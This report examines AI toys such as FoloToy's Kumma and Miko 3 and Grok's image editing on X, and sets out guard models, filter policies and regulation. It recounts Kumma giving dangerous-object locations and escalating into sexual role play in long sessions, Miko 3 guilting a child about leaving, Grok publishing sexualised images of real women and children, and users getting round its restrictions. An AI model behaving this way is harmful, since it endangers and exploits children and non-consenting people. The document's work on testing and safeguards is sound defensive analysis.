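In short exchanges about sex, drugs or violence, all three toys usually changed the subject or suggested asking an adult, though Kumma tended to give some information first. Kumma also told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes advising them to get a grown-up's help. FoloToy let customers choose a different model on its website, and when Kumma ran on one from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to strike a match. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old,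 suggested looking for matches in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace.

Kumma's worst failures came in conversations longer than ten minutes. In one, a tester talked about the cartoon Peppa Pig and ideas for a date, then mentioned "kink". Kumma listed several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other sessions of up to an hour, it became more explicit and introduced sexual role play that the tester hadn't mentioned. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask such questions. But a child may repeat a word overheard from an older sibling, and little more than one word was enough for Kumma to continue the subject on its own.

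OpenAI warned in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a toy maker could have known to test for this. The other two toys performed better. Curio's rocket still refused to discuss weapons in the middle of a long game about Norse warriors. Miko 3 didn't retain most exchanges even briefly, so long conversations couldn't build up and weaken its safeguards. When a tester told it his favourite colour and then asked what the colour was, the robot couldn't answer.

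### Suspended, withdrawn and back within two weeks

PIRG published its report on 13 November. According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025), the group announced a day later that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and its other AI toys. In a statement quoted in OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*, the company promised an audit of its model's safety, content filters, data protection and safeguards for children.

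Sales resumed on 24 November, after what FoloToy called "a full week of rigorous review". Reports disagreed about which model the bear now used. Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reported that FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the models customers could select on the portal, which suggested that OpenAI's suspension had ended. Both reports could be correct if Coze was the default and GPT-5.1 an option, but neither company answered Futurism's questions.

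PIRG tested toys again in December. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that Kumma no longer explained kink or how to light matches. This is an improvement, but a limited test of FoloToy's audit, because the company knew about those questions. PIRG also found a new problem in the Smart AI Bunny from Alilo, a Chinese company whose products are for children up to age six. The bunny discussed kink in less detail than Kumma had but seemed to encourage the user to explore it.

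In January 2026, Common Sense Media published its own study of AI toys, including Miko 3. Its chief executive advised parents not to give such toys to children under five and to be extremely cautious with older ones, according to WCBM's *AI-enabled toy warning from Common Sense Media*. But in a survey of 1,004 parents of children aged eight or under, 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering buying one (Education Week, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, 2026). Late that month, California's Senate unanimously passed a bill to stop chatbots from exposing children to sexually explicit material (CapRadio, *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children*, 2026). The bill would go further than the state's existing law on companion chatbots, but it addresses only one of the faults PIRG found.

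### The safeguards a toy maker can add

A company like FoloToy can't change GPT-4o's training, but it can write a system prompt and put filters around the model. Some filters come from the model's provider, and others are open guard models that anyone can download and run. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy and speed of several guard models, and the table uses its times for Llama Guard, Meta's series of guard models.

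| Tool | Input | Output | Delay | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The maker's instructions, sent with the conversation | No separate verdict; it shapes the answer | Usually slight | Extra text to process for every answer | The model may not follow it |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Text or images | A score for each of OpenAI's categories | One more request over the internet | Free for developers | The categories reflect general use, not a child's age |
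| Llama Guard | A request, or a request and its answer | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a category | 29 ms (version 3), 62 ms (version 4) | Free model, but the maker pays to run it | Low accuracy beside newer guards |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The maker's written policy and the text to check | A decision, with reasoning | Longer, because it reasons before deciding | Free model, but it needs more computation | Results depend on how well the maker writes the policy |

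OpenAI's moderation service covers subjects such as violence, self-harm, harassment and sexual content. Developers can set their own thresholds for its scores, but they have to recheck those thresholds when OpenAI updates the underlying model. Llama Guard's standard categories also include crimes, hate and dangerous weapons. A maker can edit the category list, but Meta trained Llama Guard mainly on its own definitions.

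Liu and colleagues rate accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

*F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)*

On harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 scored 68.8 out of 100 and the newer Llama Guard 4 scored 65.5. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a twentieth of the size of Llama Guard 4, scored 80.7 and took 33 milliseconds. A toy maker choosing a guard in 2026 therefore has better options than Llama Guard, which is the best known.

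F1 scores from a test don't carry over directly to a product where harmful messages are rare. The filter described earlier, which catches 95% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones, would score 97 in a test where half the items are harmful, but 16 in a product where one conversation in a thousand is harmful.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for companies that want to apply their own rules. The model reads the maker's policy each time it runs, rather than learning a fixed set of categories, so the maker can change a rule without retraining the model. In Karne's tests, it caught far more of the politely worded harmful requests than Llama Guard 3. Those tests used general harmful requests, so they don't show how well it would apply a policy for small children.

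Liu and colleagues measured 792 milliseconds per check for GuardReasoner-8B, which, like gpt-oss-safeguard, writes out its reasoning before it decides. They didn't time gpt-oss-safeguard itself. Checking both the child's words and the toy's answer at that speed would add about 1.6 seconds of silence to every exchange. The maker could hide part of the delay by running the first check while the main model prepares its answer. Liu and colleagues' own guard reasons in internal numbers instead of words, which cuts the time per check to 57 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter version.

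A guard that checks only requests isn't enough for a toy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard trained on pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar vocabulary, to teach it to judge intent rather than alarming words. Its developers report that the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful requests and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. But the guard doesn't check answers, and much of the explicit material in Kumma's long conversations first appeared there.

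### Why a filter for adults can fail a five-year-old

Most general-purpose filters look for content that would be harmful or illegal for a wide audience. When a tester asked Kumma where to find knives, the bear mentioned a kitchen drawer and a knife block, and recommended asking an adult. The same answer would help an adult guest making dinner. It contains no crime, threat or abuse for a filter to recognise, and is dangerous only because of the listener's age.

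Sexual content can get through for a similar reason. OpenAI's moderation category for sexual content covers material meant to arouse but excludes sex education. Kumma's first answer about kink stressed communication, trust and consent, so a filter could reasonably classify it as education, even though it was unsuitable for a child's teddy bear.

Qwen3Guard shows this difference in standards with a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Its smallest version scored 80.7 with controversial requests counted as safe, but 74.0 when Liu and colleagues counted them as unsafe. A toy maker should probably still treat them as unsafe, because the benchmarks measure agreement with general safety labels, not with what suits a small child.

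Some answers are unsuitable for children even though they contain no sensitive subject. Miko 3 told a tester that it would feel "very sad" if the tester went away, and a five-year-old may believe that leaving hurts the robot. The robot sometimes started a music video when a tester wanted to play with friends. Parents may also want to discuss death or God with their children themselves, but a filter for harmful content isn't designed to block those subjects.

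A written policy can cover all of this. For a toy meant for five-year-olds, it might read:

- Allow animals, colours, counting, songs and gentle made-up stories.
- Send questions about death, religion, bodies and family arguments to a parent.
- Block the location or use of dangerous objects, anything romantic or sexual, requests for personal details, and attempts to keep the child playing.
- Block anything that this policy doesn't clearly allow.

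The last rule matters most because a list of allowed subjects excludes "kink" without developers having to anticipate every dangerous word, as they would with a list of forbidden subjects.

### A safer version of the bear

With such a policy, each exchange could go through five steps:

1. Software turns the child's speech into text. If the software is unsure of the words, the bear asks the child to repeat them.
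2. A guard model checks whether the request fits the allowed topics.
3. The main model writes a short answer, using a system prompt and only the last few exchanges.
4. The guard checks the complete answer before the bear speaks.
5. If either check fails or takes too long, the bear plays a reply that the maker has written in advance.

Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the abbreviation for a shooting game rated for ages 17 and over, and then talked about the game to a user registered as five years old.

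The prepared reply could suggest a song or tell the child to ask a grown-up, so a false positive does much less harm than in a programming assistant. If a filter wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless requests, a child who speaks to the bear 40 times will get about two unnecessary changes of subject (0.043 × 40 = 1.7). The maker can therefore accept a higher false-positive rate so that the filter misses less. A child who has swallowed a pill or says that someone is hurting them instead needs a reply that sends them to a trusted adult immediately. The toy could also alert a parent, which none of the toys PIRG tested could do, though an alert might make things worse if the parent is hurting the child.

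Sessions should be short. Ten minutes would be a sensible starting point, since some of Kumma's failures took longer than that to appear, with a daily limit so that a child can't get more time by restarting the toy. These limits have to work on the toy itself. Miko sold parents a subscription with a daily time limit, but it applied only to part of the phone app, and the robot kept running.

Short sessions also save money, because the model processes the earlier conversation again for each answer. If every exchange adds 100 fragments of text, a conversation of *n* exchanges requires the model to process:

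*100 × n × (n + 1) / 2 fragments*

A conversation of 20 exchanges requires 21,000 fragments, and one of 200 requires about 2 million. Keeping only the latest five exchanges reduces the total for 200 to about 100,000, but the bear will then forget the name of the dragon in a long story, which makes the toy less fun.

Before selling the bear, the maker should test whole conversations, including hour-long ones with the session limit switched off. Testers should speak to the toy instead of typing, and should also play it recordings of young children. Every model a customer can select needs its own tests, and the maker has to repeat them when it changes models, as FoloToy apparently did in November. A failure rate of 1% could go unnoticed even in 300 test conversations. If 10,000 children each used the bear once a day, that rate would mean 100 bad conversations daily. The maker should therefore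 sell a small batch first and watch for complaints.

These safeguards don't answer the objection that young children shouldn't have talking AI toys at all. Rachel Franz of the child-safety group Fairplay argues in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that the toys invade children's privacy, create false trust and displace time with other people. Even a toy with perfect content filtering could do all three. Monitoring can add to the privacy problem. Curio keeps transcripts for up to 90 days so that parents can check them, and those transcripts could leak.

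### What the provider, the maker and the shop can detect

| Company | Can detect | Can't easily detect |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Harmful text sent through its API, and patterns across a developer's account | The listener's age, unless the maker supplies it, or anything sent to another provider's model |
| Toy maker | Whole conversations, the child's age setting, speech errors and parents' complaints | Weaknesses in the model that its own tests don't cover |
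| Shop | The age on the box, reviews, returns and the behaviour of a sample it tests | What the toy says in customers' homes |

OpenAI bars children under 13 from using its own services but lets other companies build children's products on its models. Under its rules, those companies must keep minors safe and, where the law requires it, get parents' consent before collecting children's data. FoloToy's talking toy, Kumma, started working before the company had asked for any consent. OpenAI told PIRG that it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations, but Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether developers have to use the tools.

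OpenAI hasn't said whether its monitoring had flagged Kumma before PIRG's report. The suspension became public a day after the report, so PIRG's tests probably prompted it. OpenAI may also not know which products use its models. Alilo advertised its bunny as running on GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no API traffic from its domain. Alilo might have bought access through an intermediary, or the advertisement might have been wrong.

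A model provider can penalize a toy maker heavily by closing its account, because the toy then loses its ability to converse. But the maker can switch to another company's model, and the closure may cost families a toy they paid for. Children who owned Moxie, an $800 robot, lost their companion when its manufacturer went out of business.

The toy maker should bear the main responsibility because it knows that the user is a small child and can test the finished toy. The model provider shares some responsibility because it knows its model's weaknesses and profits from the traffic. It could require developers to declare products for children and submit test results from long conversations before they get access. This would cost less than reading every child's chats and better protect children's privacy, though a dishonest developer could lie.

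Shops already rely on a similar system for physical hazards. US law requires independent testing of children's toys for dangers such as lead and small parts, but PIRG's R.J. Cross told CNN that AI toys were "still practically unregulated". Amazon sells Curio's rocket, and Walmart and Target sell Miko 3, so large retailers could demand conversation tests before they stock a toy. That requirement wouldn't have kept Kumma off the market, because FoloToy sold it through its own website.

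## Grok's image editing on X

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, makes the Grok chatbot and owns X, the social network where Grok has a public account. When users mention the account in a post, it replies publicly. xAI controlled every layer of this product, whereas FoloToy rented the model in its bear and shared responsibility with the model's provider for what the bear said.

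On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to The Independent. It was initially free up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Users asked Grok to undress the women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Similar requests had surfaced in May 2025, so xAI could have tested for them before the launch.

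Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the surge in Grok's image posts from 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images. Judged by usage alone, the launch would have looked like a success, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did in OpenAI's trial.

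### How many images were sexualised?

Conger and colleagues analysed Grok's output for the New York Times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued over earlier research on X, made a separate estimate. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's counts. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports a third analysis, by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics.

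| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images from 1–7 January, sorted by two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | A random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, 29 December–8 January, sorted with the help of AI | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million; 101 showed children, or about 23,000 |
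| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 25 December–1 January, with ages judged by Google's Gemini | 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire"; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

Each image in CCDH's sample stands for about 231 images on X. Chance matters little for the total of 3 million, but more for the images of children, because the sample contained only 101. The 95% range for that count is:

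*101 ± 1.96 × √101 = about 81 to 121*

Multiplying by 231 gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images of children. The range accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in judging age or content.

Definitions affect the totals much more. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total would include a man who asked Grok to put him in swimming trunks. The Times counted only women. Neither figure measures how many people consented to their picture or objected to it. AI Forensics' youngest group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults.

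Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is CCDH's estimate rather than a minimum, and it covers "sexualised" images, some of which may not meet the legal definition. But even the Times's lower total works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

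### What each restriction left open

On 8 January, X began letting only subscribers request images from Grok's account, and the number of images fell sharply. TechSpot (2026) presumed that subscribers would behave better because X holds their names and card details, but they could still request the same edits. People who didn't pay could still use the separate Grok app, and The Verge found that they could also use an editing feature within X. The main gain was that fewer of these images appeared automatically in public replies.

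**A block on revealing edits.** On 14 January, the company announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. This was the first of the new restrictions to limit what the images could show. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

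Musk invited people on X to try to break the new moderation. Anthropic had publicly challenged people to break its weapons filters, but on a demonstration version of Claude. Grok was a live product, so a successful attempt could produce a sexual image of a real person.

xAI also said it would block such images in places where making them is illegal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026). Grok began to refuse these requests in the UK, but TechSpot (2026) relays The Verge's finding that users there could still undress real women in pictures through X itself, with free accounts. A country block also applies only to requests made from that country, so it doesn't protect a woman in Britain from a user elsewhere.

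Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says xAI restricted the standalone service in January too, preventing people from making or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes. This seems to conflict with what the Times found on the app and website, unless the restriction applied only in some countries or took effect later. xAI has since stopped users with UK internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornographic images on the service.

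Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users told it the subject hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. This failure is harder to excuse than the leotard images because users had stated the lack of consent in their requests. In June 2026, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

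X was also slow to remove images that Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that some images stayed online after X removed the posts containing them.

### The safeguards that suit an image editor

Four ordinary safeguards apply here. The last column gives what xAI said it had in place.

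| Safeguard | How it would work | Main weakness | In place, by xAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter | Refuses a request to undress or sexualise someone | Misses innocent wording | At most as part of the "technological measures" of 14 January |
| Image classifier | Compares the original with the edited picture and stops edits that expose more of the body | Misjudges borderline clothing and people's ages | At most as part of the same measures |
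| Ban on editing real people | Applies whatever the wording | Stops people editing pictures of themselves | From 14 January, for revealing clothing only |
| Limit on public posting | Delivers the picture privately, or holds it for a check | The user can still share it | From 8 January, through the limit to subscribers |

Before these changes, X relied on measures that work after publication. It said it removed illegal content, suspended accounts and worked with the police.

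An image classifier can't determine whether the person in a photograph has agreed to an edit. A rule against sexualising any real person removes the need to establish consent, and it also covers teenagers whose age the software would misjudge. However, it restricts adults editing their own holiday pictures and shops that sell swimwear. xAI could let some of them prove that a picture is theirs, but this would require an identity check.

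Harmful requests are usually rare enough for false alarms to swamp a filter, but in January they were extremely common. Suppose a filter had caught 95% of the sexualised images in the Times's estimate and wrongly stopped 5% of the other 2.6 million:

- Sexualised images stopped: 95% of 1.8 million = 1.71 million
- Other images stopped: 5% of 2.6 million = 130,000
- Precision: 1.71 / (1.71 + 0.13) = about 93%

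Even a fairly crude filter would have been right most of the time during the craze. It would have been less accurate afterward, so xAI could have started with a strict threshold and relaxed it later, as Anthropic did with Fable's biology filter.

Staffing may be part of the explanation. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Plaintiffs suing xAI allege that it lacked "industry-standard guardrails". xAI had also marketed a "Spicy Mode" for adult material, and the more sexual content a product allows, the more its filters have to distinguish permitted images from forbidden ones.

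### Musk's objections

X held users responsible, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This position has some merit, since the user chooses the victim and other software can produce similar pictures. But Grok also published the images, and penalties come only after people have seen them. At 200,000 images a day, X couldn't have reviewed each one by hand.

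On 14 January, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. That doesn't contradict CCDH's count, which included images that weren't naked, such as a girl's school selfie that a user had turned into a bikini picture. His statement is harder to reconcile with a review by AI Forensics of about 800 items from Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics reported that almost a tenth appeared to show very young people in sexual activity.

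After Prime Minister Keir Starmer raised the possibility of banning X in Britain, Musk accused his government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". The objection is serious when a government proposes to block a social network, because most of the people it would silence had never asked Grok for such a picture. It also has some force against a ban on editing images of all real people, which would cover political satire. AI Forensics found more than 350 public figures in Grok's images, about a third of them political.

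The free-speech argument is much weaker as a defence of realistic sexual pictures of private people, which add little to public debate and may drive their subjects off the platform. Ofcom's powers are also narrower than the accusation of censorship implies. Mann (2026) explains in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom judges whether a platform's precautions are adequate and doesn't tell it which posts to remove.

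### Investigations and blocks

Three Asian countries acted fastest, by cutting off access to Grok:

- **Indonesia:** blocked on 10 January, restored on 1 February
- **Malaysia:** blocked on 11 January, restored on 23 January
- **Philippines:** blocked on 16 January, restored on 21 January

Malaysia lifted its block after X announced new safety measures, and the Philippines lifted its own after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Reuters and Wired later found that the problem continued. A block gives a government quick leverage, most of which the government loses when it restores access.

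Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining whether X assessed the risk before changing its service, prevented illegal images and removed them quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in extreme cases ask a court to block the site. By mid-October, it had gathered its evidence but hadn't reached a provisional decision. The investigation revealed that accounts could see some pornography on X without an age check, and X then fixed the problem. Ofcom couldn't investigate the creation of images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots.

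The European Commission opened its own case in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Platforms must also send the Commission a special risk assessment before launching features as significant as Grok's, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that platforms shouldn't be able to leave built-in services out of their self-assessments. The Commission's case was still open in early December.

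On 14 January, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating whether xAI had broken state law. Nine days later, 35 state attorneys general called on the company to stop Grok from producing sexual deepfakes. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California, saying a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images. Baltimore brought a consumer protection case the same month. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued over fake sexualised images of herself.

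Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law, before Ofcom or the Commission reached a conclusion. French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February, and prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing in April, but he didn't attend.

### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions. A provider breaks the ban if its system meets either of these tests:

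1. The system's purpose is to make such material.
2. People can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse.

The second test is the relevant one for Grok because it covers general image editors that people misuse. A company can keep selling such an editor if its safeguards work. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such safeguards. The law doesn't specify how many failures "reliably" allows, and that limit will determine how much harmless editing companies block to be safe.

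The ban may also fail to cover much of what happened in January. For adults, it covers "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activity, so a realistic picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini might fall outside it. The ban applies only to realistic material, which leaves room for cartoons and drawn satire and partly answers the free-speech objection. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

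Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Enforcement has started unevenly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act, 15 months after the deadline. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new prohibition before it had enforced the Digital Services Act against X. But the new prohibition also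 covers standalone apps that make the images in private, whereas the Digital Services Act applies to platforms that spread them.
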